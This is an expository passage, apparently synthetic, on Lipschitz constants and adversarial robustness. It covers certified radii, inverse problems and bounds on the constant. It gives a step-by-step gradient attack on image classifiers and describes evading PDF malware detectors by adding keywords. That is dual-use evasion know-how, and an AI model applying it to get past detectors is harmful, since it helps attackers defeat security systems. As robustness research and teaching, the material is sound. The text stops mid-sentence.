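# Lipschitz constants and adversarial vulnerability in neural predictors

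## Lipschitz constants, small perturbations and inverse problems

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 3, two inputs that lie 0.1 apart never produce outputs more than 0.3 apart. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a German mathematician who used such a bound to prove that certain differential equations have exactly one solution. Machine-learning researchers took up the constant because many trained neural networks react sharply to input changes that no person would notice, and the constant limits how large that reaction can be. It applies both to networks that classify images by turning them into lists of scores and to networks that restore images, for example by rebuilding a sharp photograph from a shrunken copy.

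### The constant of a function and of a linear layer

Write f for the function and x and x′ for two inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs in a stated set. The double bars stand for a norm, which is a way of measuring length; ordinary Euclidean length will do for now. Some functions have no finite L. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 never jumps, but its graph becomes vertical at 0, and pairs of inputs close to 0 exceed any ceiling one cares to name.

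Most of a neural network's arithmetic happens in linear layers, which multiply the input by a matrix W and add a fixed vector. The fixed vector cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the output difference is simply W times the input difference. Take the matrix with first row (3, 0) and second row (4, 5), and an input difference (s, t). The output difference is (3s, 4s + 5t), and its squared length is

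9s² + (4s + 5t)² = 25s² + 40st + 25t².

If the input difference has length 1, then s² + t² = 1 and the expression becomes 25 + 40st. The product st reaches its maximum of ½ when s and t are equal. The squared length is then 45, so the matrix stretches that direction by √45, about 6.71. It stretches the direction with s = −t least, by √5, about 2.24. These two factors are the singular values of W. The matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the most it can stretch any input difference, so it equals the largest singular value, also called the spectral norm.

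Changing either input alone by 1 changes the output by 5. Testing the inputs one at a time would therefore suggest a Lipschitz constant of 5 and miss the worst case, which occurs only when both inputs change together.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network, though often a very loose one. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a controlled constant, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, has a finite constant. The size of the constant therefore matters more than whether it is finite, and training alone does not show how large it is.

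### Slopes, regions and norms

For a nonlinear function, the Jacobian takes the place of W. The Jacobian at an input x is the matrix of all partial derivatives at x, where the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. Very close to x, the function changes approximately as if multiplied by this matrix, so the Jacobian's largest singular value is the most that a tiny change at x can be magnified. To bound the effect of a larger change, we can divide the straight line between two inputs into short steps. Each step is magnified by at most the largest singular value found along the line, so the total change in output is at most that value times the distance between the inputs. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states that for a function with a single output on a convex set (one that contains the whole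 line between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant equals the greatest length the gradient reaches. Networks built on the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have kinks where no derivative exists, but they are linear between the kinks, so the same reasoning applies piece by piece.

A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the set of inputs considered. The global constant covers all inputs, while a local one covers only a small region around one input. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, is steepest at 0, where its slope is ¼. Its global constant is therefore ¼, and Luo and colleagues correct earlier work that had given it as 1. Near an input of 6, the local constant is only about 0.0025, a hundred times smaller. The function x² has no global constant, but on the interval from −1 to 1 its constant is 2.

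A Lipschitz constant also depends on the choice of norms. The two most common norms in this literature are the Euclidean norm and the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single coordinate. Under the maximum norm on both sides, the small matrix above has constant 9 instead of 6.71, since the input difference (1, 1) gives the output (3, 9). The gap can be much larger for images. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels of a small picture, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01. The score's constant is 0.28 under the Euclidean norm on the input and 7.84 under the maximum norm, which is larger by a factor of 28, the square root of 784. Moving each pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 can therefore shift the score by 0.784. A Lipschitz constant is hard to interpret unless its norms are stated, and constants under different norms cannot be compared directly.

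### How an attack finds a harmful perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change the output as much as possible or in some harmful way. Random noise of the same size usually changes the output much less. Suppose a layer has 10,000 inputs, with one singular value of 100 and all the others equal to 1. A change in the worst direction is magnified by a factor of 100, but the root-mean-square factor for a random direction is only about 1.4, because a random direction has almost no component along the worst one. An attacker can use gradients to find the worst direction quickly.

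Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, described one of the standard procedures, which they called the basic iterative method. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), notes its other name, I-FGSM, for iterative fast gradient sign method. It uses the same machinery as training. During training, a program computes how the loss (a number that is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability) depends on the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss depends on the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

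1. Start from the original image, with pixel values between 0 and 255, and fix a budget ε, say 8 grey levels per pixel.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Raise each pixel with a positive gradient by one grey level, and lower each pixel with a negative gradient by one.
4. Clip the result: return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the budget, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
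5. Go back to step 2 with the changed image. For a budget of 8, Kurakin and colleagues' rule gives ten rounds.

Step 3 uses only the gradient's sign because the budget applies to each pixel separately. For a small change to the image, the increase in the loss is the sum over all pixels of the gradient times the pixel's change. Each pixel therefore contributes most by moving as far as the budget allows in the direction that increases the loss, however small its gradient. The procedure repeats because the gradient is valid only near the current image and must be recomputed as the image changes.

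The older one-step version changes the image by the whole budget at once. Kurakin and colleagues compared it with the iterative method on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, using a classifier called Inception v3. At their smallest budget, 2 grey levels, the one-step method already halved the share of images the classifier labelled correctly with its first choice. The iterative method did more damage at budgets below 48 grey levels. At large budgets the one-step method did more damage, but it did so by adding so much noise that people can no longer recognise the picture either.

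Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalises the procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from random points inside the budget and replace clipping with projection, which moves a perturbation to the nearest point in any set the budget permits. Projection and clipping are the same when each pixel has a separate limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

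To see how close such a search comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at widely scattered points, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to. Each perturbation an attack finds therefore proves that the Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the magnification observed, but a failed attack proves nothing about perturbations nobody tried.

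### The discovery of adversarial examples

Attackers were evading classifiers before the current generation of neural networks. According to the historical survey *Wild Patterns* (2017), the first systematic attacks targeted linear classifiers, with spam filters as the main example, and the view then spread that nonlinear classifiers might be harder to evade.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested that view with a gradient attack much like the one above. They first changed a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier labelled it a "7", though to the eye it resembled a 7 only weakly. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Deleting content can break a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords. Adding five to ten got almost any malicious file past a linear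 detector.

In the researchers' test, the neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool because their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. When the researchers added a term that drew the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, it found changes that fooled the networks. The local Lipschitz constant around the malicious files was tiny, but an attacker who could change the files enough to leave the flat region could still evade detection.

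Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered input. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), people could not tell the team's altered ImageNet pictures from the originals, and a picture made to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data. Szegedy's team also proposed a first explanation based on Lipschitz constants. According to Brau and colleagues, the team treated the network as a series of operations, bounded how much each could amplify a perturbation, and found that the bounds were particularly large.

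That explanation is sound but incomplete. Large upper bounds allow for instability but do not prove it, since the worst directions of successive layers need not align. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* stresses that linear classifiers share the weakness, so depth is not essential to it. In the weighted sum of 784 pixels, for example, many changes that are each too small to notice can all push the score in the same direction.

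### Predictors that output a class and predictors that output a signal

A classifier normally computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores change gradually as the input changes, but the output class changes abruptly. Suppose the output is 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and take two images on opposite sides of the boundary between the classes. If the images are 0.001 apart, the output changes by 1,000 times as much as the input, and if they are a millionth apart, by a million times as much. No finite Lipschitz constant holds for every such pair. Brau and colleagues therefore observe that only a classifier's score function can be Lipschitz, and that the term "Lipschitz classifier" refers to its scores. The constant still limits how easily the decision can change, because when the scores change slowly and one class has a clear lead, the input must change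 by some minimum amount before another class can overtake it.

Other networks output a signal, such as an image or a sound recording. Their output does not jump between discrete labels, so the Lipschitz constant L bounds it directly. If the input moves by a distance d, the output moves by at most L times d. The same gradient attack applies, except that the attacker maximises the distance between the outputs for the changed and original inputs. That distance is zero at the original input, and its square has zero gradient there, so the search has to start from a small random perturbation.

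A large change in the output is not always harmful, however. A misclassification is an error, but if a perturbation changes the hair texture in a restored photograph, the new restoration may be just as believable as the old one.

### Inverse problems and the posterior distribution

An inverse problem is the task of recovering a signal from an incomplete or noisy measurement of it. Examples include restoring a photograph, denoising, and reconstructing magnetic resonance images from scanner data. The process that turns the original signal into the measurement is called the degradation.

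In 4× super-resolution, the degradation shrinks an image by a factor of four in each direction, and the task is to enlarge it again. A grey patch of 128 by 128 pixels, which holds 16,384 numbers, becomes one of 32 by 32, with 1,024 numbers. Suppose each pixel in the small image is the plain average of a four-by-four block (practical methods use a weighted average, but the same argument applies). A uniform grey block at level 100 and a fine chequerboard of levels 80 and 120 both give a measured value of 100, as do countless other blocks. Each measured value fixes one combination of sixteen unknowns and leaves fifteen degrees of freedom.

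The candidates that fit the measurement are not equally likely, since most look like static and few look like anything a camera would record. The posterior distribution gives the probability of each original once the measurement is known. Bayes' rule multiplies how common an original is among natural images by how probable the measurement would be if that original were the true one, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If only two originals fit a measurement, both equally well, and one is three times as common as the other, their posterior probabilities are ¾ and ¼.

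Plain shrinking and JPEG compression are deterministic degradations because the same original always gives the same measurement. Noise and random blur make a degradation stochastic, but the posterior works the same way. Suppose the original is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement adds independent noise drawn from the same distribution. If the measurement is 1, the posterior for the original is normal with mean ½ and variance ½. Half of the measurement's variance comes from noise, so the best guess lies halfway between the measurement and the prior mean.

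Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, call a degradation invertible if, for almost every measurement, the posterior assigns all its probability to one original. Neither example above meets that condition. A deterministic estimator always returns the same output for the same measurement, so in the two-candidate case it can give only one answer. A posterior sampler draws its output at random from the posterior, so it would return the more common candidate with probability three-quarters. Only the deterministic estimator is a function of the measurement alone, so the Lipschitz constant as defined above applies to it directly. Ohayon and colleagues take that constant over the measurements that can occur.

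### The Wasserstein distance

Judging whether restored images look natural as a group means comparing their probability distribution with that of real images. The Wasserstein distance is a common way to do this. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of sand with a total weight of 1, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the sand must be moved to turn one pile into the other. It is therefore also called the earth mover's distance.

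Suppose one distribution puts probability ½ at 0 and ½ at 1, and another puts ½ at 0 and ½ at 3. The plan with the smallest average distance leaves the probability at 0 in place and moves the other half from 1 to 3. Half the probability moves a distance of 2, so the average is 1. Moving the probability at 0 to 3 and the probability at 1 to 0 would give an average of 2, but the definition uses only the best plan. A variant takes the square root of the average squared distance, which is about 1.41 here. Under either version, two distributions can be close even if they have no outcome in common. For example, a distribution with all its probability at 0 is only 0.01 away from one with all its probability at 0.01.

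The same definition covers distributions of pairs, and Ohayon and colleagues use it to compare images together with their measurements. Suppose the original is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the measurement repeats it, so that the true pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A faulty method that always returns the opposite value produces the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its outputs alone have the same distribution as the originals, so the distance between those two distributions is zero. The distance between the distributions of pairs is 1, because all the probability mass has to move one unit.

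## What the constant guarantees and what it leaves open

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a predictor's output can change under any perturbation up to a given size, including perturbations no attacker has tried. Finding a perturbation size below which a classifier's decision cannot change also requires the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores.

### How far an output signal can move

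If δ is the perturbation, the bound on an output signal is

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖.

Suppose a 4× super-resolution network has L = 5 in the Euclidean norm, and someone changes each of the 1,024 measured pixels by one grey level. The perturbation has length √1024 = 32, so the restored image changes by at most 5 × 32 = 160. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 16,384 output pixels, each pixel changes by 1.25 grey levels, which nobody would notice. If it is spread evenly over a single four-by-four block, each pixel there changes by 40 grey levels, which leaves a visible blotch. The bound allows both because it limits the total size of the change, not its position or appearance.

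The bound also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A network that returns the same grey square for every measurement has a Lipschitz constant of 0. If a network's restoration of the clean measurement is a distance e from the true image, its restoration after a perturbation δ is within e + L‖δ‖ of the true image, and L controls only the second term.

For signals, a large L also implies that the network is sensitive somewhere. L is the smallest number that satisfies the definition, so if L is 5, the network magnifies the difference between some two inputs by at least 4.99. If the set of inputs is convex, some local slope must be about as large, so somewhere in the set the network magnifies a tiny perturbation almost fivefold. If the slope is that large at a real measurement, the network is sensitive there. A large global constant is weaker evidence, since the steep slope may occur only at inputs that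 no camera would produce. An upper bound on the constant is not evidence of sensitivity.

### From a margin to a certified radius

For a classifier, the bound has to show how large a perturbation must be before another score can catch up with the highest. Let F be the score function, y the class with the highest score at x, and j any rival class. A perturbation changes the whole list of scores by some vector, and the Lipschitz constant limits that vector's length to L‖δ‖. In the Euclidean norm, the most damaging vector of a given length lowers the winner's score and raises the rival's by the same amount a. Its length is √2 · a, and the lead falls by 2a, which is √2 times the length. The lead therefore falls by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖, and the decision cannot change as long as

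‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With scores of 4 and 1 and L = 2, it is 3/2.83, or about 1.06. A perturbation of that size can move the scores by at most 2.12. In the worst case, the 4 falls to 2.5 and the 1 rises to 2.5, so the two scores tie.

Brau and colleagues give the formula for the whole family of p-norms. The p-norm adds up the p-th powers of the absolute entries and takes the p-th root, so p = 2 is the Euclidean norm, and p = ∞ stands for the maximum norm. The certified radius is

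margin / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The factor 2^(1/q) comes from Hölder's inequality, which bounds the dot product of two vectors by the p-norm of one times the q-norm of the other. The change in the lead is the dot product of the score change with a vector that has 1 for the winner, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. The q-norm of that vector is (1 + 1)^(1/q) = 2^(1/q). In the maximum norm, q is 1 and the factor is 2, because the winner's score can fall by the full L‖δ‖ while the rival's rises by the same amount. The formula uses the same norm for inputs and scores, and L must be the constant for that norm.

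Some two-class networks output a single score F(x) and classify by its sign. The decision can change only if the score reaches zero, so the certified radius is |F(x)|/L, without the extra factor.

With several scores, using one constant for the whole list can make the certified radius needlessly small. Suppose the input is a single number x and the two scores are 10x + 3 and 10x. The first class always leads by 3, so no perturbation changes the decision. Yet the pair of scores has a Euclidean constant of 14.1, and the formula gives a certified radius of only 0.15. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, avoid this by using a separate constant for each difference F_y − F_j. They certify an input against perturbations of size ε if the lead over every other class exceeds ε times the constant for that pair. In the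 example, the difference between the scores never changes, so its constant is 0 and the radius is unlimited.

### Stable predictions and correct predictions

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that a network that is confidently wrong at x, with a large certified radius, stays wrong throughout the surrounding region. In the extreme case, a classifier that always outputs "cat" has an infinite certified radius at every input.

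Researchers usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a classifier that always predicts "cat" scores 10 per cent at every radius.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under any attack is an upper bound. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and certifies 500 of those for a radius of 0.5. An attack with the same budget then changes the decision on 200 of the remaining 300. At least 500 images are therefore robust and at most 600 can be, so the true robust accuracy is between 50 and 60 per cent. The robustness of the other 100 correctly classified images is unknown, because they were neither certified nor successfully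 attacked.

Averaging the certified radii, instead of counting how many exceed a threshold, can favor a poor classifier. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) studied such an average for two-class networks with constant 1, counting the radius of each misclassified input as negative. The highest total that any such network can reach over the two classes equals the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of their inputs. Béthune and colleagues also proved that there are pairs of classes with no inputs in common for which every network with the highest average has an error rate arbitrarily close to one half. A network can raise its average by increasing the radii of inputs far from the boundary while misclassifying many inputs near it.

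A robust network may also lack a certificate, because it can resist every perturbation below some size while nobody has a usable bound on its Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues contrast this with a linear classifier, for which a simple formula gives an input's distance to the decision boundary, even when that distance is tiny.

### Using slopes near the input instead of a global constant

The formula above uses the steepest slope anywhere, although a small perturbation can only reach inputs close to x. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a certificate that depends only on nearby slopes. It applies to any classifier whose scores have continuous derivatives, and it works as follows:

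1. Choose a search radius R around x, in the p-norm.
2. For each rival class j, find the largest value that ‖∇F_y(z) − ∇F_j(z)‖_q takes at any point z within R of x. Here ∇ stands for the gradient, and q is again the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Call this largest value G_j(R).
3. Divide the lead over each rival, F_y(x) − F_j(x), by G_j(R), and keep the smallest result.
4. The certified radius is that result or R, whichever is smaller.
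5. Repeat with other values of R and keep the best certificate.

The proof tracks how the lead changes along the straight line from x to x + δ. The total change is the average, along the line, of the dot product between the lead's gradient and δ. By Hölder's inequality, the size of this change is at most G_j(R)‖δ‖, provided the line stays within R of x. The lead can therefore fall to zero only if ‖δ‖ is at least the lead at x divided by G_j(R). The certificate cannot exceed R because G_j(R) does not bound the gradient farther out. Increasing R raises this cap but may bring in steeper regions, which would increase G_j(R).

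A linear classifier has the same slopes everywhere, so its certificate equals the true distance to the decision boundary. The weighted sum of 784 pixels from the previous section has constants of 0.28 for the Euclidean norm and 7.84 for the maximum norm. If the sum gives the predicted class a lead of 0.5, the smallest change that removes the lead has Euclidean length 0.5/0.28, or about 1.79. In the maximum norm, the smallest change is 0.5/7.84, so moving every pixel by about 0.064 is enough if no pixel reaches the end of its range.

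Hein and Andriushchenko compared local and global certificates on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The local certificate was always larger. For an MNIST network trained without any special measures, the global certificate was on average 69 per cent of the local one. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, it was 13 per cent. They used an upper bound on the global constant, obtained by multiplying the contributions of the two layers, so part of the gap may come from a tighter local calculation rather than from looking only at nearby slopes.

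The global constant is practical because it only has to be computed once, after which each certificate takes a single run of the network. Some later work kept it for that reason or for simplicity. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) describes a method for training networks with large margins. It still uses global constants and lists this as a limitation because the resulting bounds can be too conservative.

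### Large constants without vulnerability

A small Lipschitz constant, together with a good margin, implies robustness, but a large constant does not imply that a classifier is vulnerable. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) states the widely shared expectation that networks with smaller constants will be more robust. Two simple examples show that a classifier's constant alone does not determine how robust it is.

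The first is a change of scale. If we multiply all scores by 10, the scores 4 and 1 become 40 and 10, and L rises from 2 to 20. The margin rises from 3 to 30, so the certified radius is still about 1.06. The highest score remains the highest at every input, so an attacker needs the same perturbations as before. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing all scores by L turns any network with a finite constant into one with constant 1. The new network has the same accuracy and the same adversarial examples, so a small constant alone does not show that a network is robust.

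Rescaling does change the network's confidence. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two classes, scores of 4 and 1 give the first class a probability of 95 per cent. Multiplying both scores by ten brings that probability within one part in ten trillion of certainty, and dividing them by ten lowers it to 57 per cent. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Temperature scaling is a common way to fix a badly calibrated classifier. After training, an engineer divides all scores by one number T, the temperature, chosen to make the probabilities fit a separate set of examples. Chiron and colleagues show that T cancels from the certified radius,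 because it divides both the margin and the constant. Temperature scaling can therefore correct a network's confidence but cannot make the network more robust.

Limiting L during training differs from rescaling the scores afterwards because it affects what the network learns. Chiron and colleagues trained networks under different limits and found the best calibration at a constant of about 32. They also rescaled the scores of a network trained with constant 1. If the limit had only changed the scale, the best factor would again have been about 32, but it was about 1.85. They attribute this to the network's much lower accuracy, which made lower confidence appropriate. They also argue that a tight limit can make good probabilities impossible. If the true probability of a class rises from near 0 to near 1 over a short distance, a network with a small constant cannot match the rise and gives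 intermediate values instead. Rescaling does not change the network's decisions, but its probabilities depend on the size of the constant.

LiST, short for Lipschitz Scaling Training, uses this connection to choose the limit automatically. After each pass through the training data, it finds the best temperature T on a separate set of examples and divides the limit on the Lipschitz constant by T. An overconfident network has T above 1, so its limit tightens, while an underconfident network's limit loosens. The process settles where T equals 1, which gives a calibrated network. However, the rule adjusts the limit only for calibration, and a tighter limit might give larger certified radii with somewhat lower accuracy.

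Ordinary training has no such limit, and it can raise the constant even when a larger one would not improve the decisions. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It approaches zero as that probability approaches 1, but doesn't reach zero at any finite score. In the two-class example, multiplying the scores by 10 lowers the loss from about 0.049 to almost zero without changing the decision. Béthune and colleagues proved that if training drives this loss to zero on examples with at least two different labels, the constant must grow without limit. They also measured a network's weights during 25 passes through MNIST, and found that the spectral norm rose fivefold while accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 99 per cent. These figures do not show whether the network became easier to attack, which would depend on whether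 the margins grew as fast as the slopes.

### A steep boundary far from the data

The second example changes the shape of the score. Let the input be a single number x, let the score be tanh(kx), and let the sign of the score decide the class. The function tanh is S-shaped, rising from −1 to 1, and its steepest slope is 1, at zero, so tanh(kx) has Lipschitz constant k. The decision changes at x = 0 for any k > 0, so the distance from an input to the decision boundary is always |x|. Increasing k makes the score change more steeply at the boundary but does not move the boundary closer to the data.

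At x = 1, the certificates are as follows.

| k (the Lipschitz constant) | Radius from the global constant | Radius from nearby slopes | True distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1 |

The global certificate shrinks because the steepest slope gets steeper, while the one based on nearby slopes improves because the steep region gets narrower, so the search radius R can extend further before reaching it. Hein and Andriushchenko make the same point about classifiers in general. An ideal robust classifier has scores that are nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between them. These sharp transitions determine its global Lipschitz constant, although they may lie far from every relevant input.

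A guarantee requires a bound on the slope throughout a region, because the slope at the input alone can be badly misleading. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, note that a network's constant does not show which of two images is easier to attack. To compare images, they estimate the distance to misclassification by dividing the increase in loss needed for an error by the length of the loss gradient at the image. This is a reasonable way to rank images when the gradient changes slowly. But for the score tanh(10x) at x = 1, the same kind of estimate gives a distance of about 12 million when the true distance is 1, because the curve is almost flat there. The flat scores around malicious PDF files, described in the previous section, are a practical example of this problem.

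Neither example works for a network that outputs a signal. Multiplying a restored photograph by 10 ruins it. And if the output follows tanh(100x), changing an input close to zero by 0.01 gives a very different result, whether or not there is a decision boundary nearby. In such a network, a large local slope is enough for a small perturbation to change the result a great deal. Distance from the data still matters, since a steep region does no harm if no perturbed measurement can reach it.

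A large ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant proves that a classifier's decision is stable. If the ratio is small, the decision may be fragile, or the bound may be too cautious, as it is for tanh(100x) at x = 1. Showing that the classifier is vulnerable requires finding a perturbation that changes its decision.

### Networks with constant 1 can draw any boundary

A classifier with a low Lipschitz constant can still draw complex boundaries. Béthune and colleagues proved this by constructing a score with constant 1 for an arbitrary boundary. Suppose two classes occupy non-overlapping sets A and B that include their own edges. The boundary consists of all points equally far from A and B. The score is the signed distance function, which gives a point's distance to the boundary, positive on A's side and negative on B's side. Its sign gives the right class everywhere in A and B.

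To check that the constant is 1, take any two points x and x′. If they lie on the same side of the boundary, let z be the boundary point nearest to x′. The distance from x to the boundary is at most ‖x − z‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − z‖, so it exceeds the distance from x′ to the boundary by at most ‖x − x′‖. The same argument works with the points exchanged. If they lie on opposite sides, the line segment between them crosses the boundary at some point z. Their scores differ by the sum of their distances to the boundary, which is at most ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖ = ‖x − x′‖.

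For this score, the certified radius |F(x)|/L equals the true distance to the boundary. Béthune and colleagues show that among classifiers with the highest possible accuracy, the signed distance to the ideal boundary gives the best certificates. Nobody can write down this function for a real task, because that requires knowing the ideal boundary in advance. Brau and colleagues use the term "signed distance classifiers" for classifiers whose certified radius equals the true distance, and they describe networks designed to approximate this property.

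Béthune and colleagues supported the proof with two experiments. In the first, they trained a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to reproduce the signed distance to the fourth iteration of a Koch snowflake, a jagged fractal curve. In the second, they randomly labelled the images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and trained another such network until it reproduced 99.96 per cent of the labels. The network had to memorise these labels because they had no pattern to learn.

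These results concern which boundaries are possible, not how far they lie from the data. If two pictures with different labels are a distance of 1 apart, any classifier that gets both right must have a boundary within 0.5 of at least one of them. A network that memorises random labels will have many boundaries between similar pictures, so its certified radii there will be small even though its constant is 1. The results also apply only to classification. Béthune and colleagues accept that limiting the constant restricts what a network can do when it predicts numbers. For example, the function 3x has constant 3, and no function with constant 1 can stay close to it over a long interval.

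### The limits that Huster and colleagues found

Huster, Chiang and Chadha make a narrower argument than their title, which suggests that the constant itself is a poor defence. They first show that a classifier with a suitable constant could in principle give strong guarantees. Suppose any two training examples with different labels are more than a distance c apart. We can then define a score that is 1 at each positive example and −1 at each negative example, changes linearly to 0 at a distance of c/2 from each example, and is 0 everywhere else. This score has constant 2/c and classifies every training example correctly under any perturbation shorter than c/2.

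Huster and colleagues found that 95 per cent of MNIST images lie at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another class in the Euclidean norm, and for CIFAR-10 the figure is 4.58. The construction would therefore certify radii of about 2.03 and 2.29 for those images, far larger than certification methods offered at the time. But it only shows what is possible, because the function memorises its examples and they expect it to do badly on new ones.

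The usual way of bounding L, multiplying the constants of the layers, can overestimate it. For example, the absolute value |x| has constant 1, and a ReLU network can compute it with two layers. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), ReLU replaces the negative member with zero, and the second layer adds the two. In the maximum norm, the first layer has constant 1 and the second has constant 2, so the product is 2. A certificate based on this product is half as large as one based on the true constant.

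Huster and colleagues proved that no other ReLU network avoids this loss. Their proof adds up all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the size of the slope at each far end. For |x|, the slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and has size 1 at both ends, so the total is 4. A ReLU network whose layer constants multiply to k has a total of at most 2k, so k must be at least 2. The sine function also has constant 1, but its slope never stops rising and falling, so its total is infinite and no finite k is enough for a ReLU network to approximate it along the whole line.

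They saw a similar limit in training. On MNIST, they penalised the product of the layer constants in a network with 500 hidden units. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified radii up to a point, after which it only reduced accuracy. Adding layers helped little. On both training and new images, the certified radii stayed well below what their construction shows to be possible.

Béthune and colleagues cite this paper as an example of the belief that networks with a limited constant are less expressive, but the two papers' results are compatible. If we divide a ReLU network's scores by the product of its layer constants, the rescaled network has a product of 1 and exactly the same decision boundary. Limiting the product restricts how large the scores can be. With a product of 1, a ReLU network can compute |x|/2 but not |x|, so its certificates can be half the true distance or less.

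Béthune and colleagues avoid this particular loss by using GroupSort, an activation function that sorts numbers in pairs instead of replacing negative ones with zero. To compute |x|, the first layer again produces (x, −x), GroupSort puts the larger number first, and the second layer reads off that number. Both layers now have constant 1, so the product of their constants is also 1. With enough units, such networks can approximate any single-score function with constant 1, including the signed distance function, as closely as desired on a bounded set of inputs.

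## Estimating the constant of a trained network

A network's weights determine its Lipschitz constant, but for most networks nobody knows how to calculate the exact value in a reasonable time. Researchers instead look for proven upper and lower bounds.

Only an upper bound on the constant can certify a prediction. The classifier from the previous section has a margin of 3, a constant of 2 and a certified radius of about 1.06. If we use an upper bound of 20 instead of the true constant, the formula gives a radius of 0.106, which is valid but smaller than necessary. If we use a lower bound of 1, it gives 2.12, and a perturbation of size 1.5 might change the decision even though it falls within that radius. A lower bound does prove that the network is at least that sensitive somewhere, because it comes from a real pair of inputs or from the slope at a real input.

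### Why the exact value is hard to compute

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single output that adds up the hidden units, each hidden unit is either on, and passes its value forward, or off, and outputs zero. The network's gradient at an input is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that any input can produce. Three units have 8 possible on-off patterns, 20 units have about a million, and 100 units have more than 10³⁰.

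In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved that finding the constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers of weights. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, even if it avoids checking every on-off pattern. The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, maximising a certain kind of quadratic function over a high-dimensional cube. Scaman and Virmaux choose the network's weights so that each on-off pattern corresponds to a corner of the cube and the squared length of the gradient equals the function's value there. An algorithm that quickly computed the constant of every such network would therefore also solve the cube problem quickly.

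The result concerns the worst case, and the constant can still be estimated for some small networks. If a network has up to about five inputs, a program can measure the slope at every point of a fine grid.

### Multiplying the constants of the layers

The simplest upper bound follows a perturbation through the network one layer at a time. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. If a layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), its outputs for x and x′ therefore differ by at most ‖W(x − x′)‖, which is at most ‖W‖ · ‖x − x′‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. The next layer can magnify that difference by at most its own spectral norm, and so on. After K layers,

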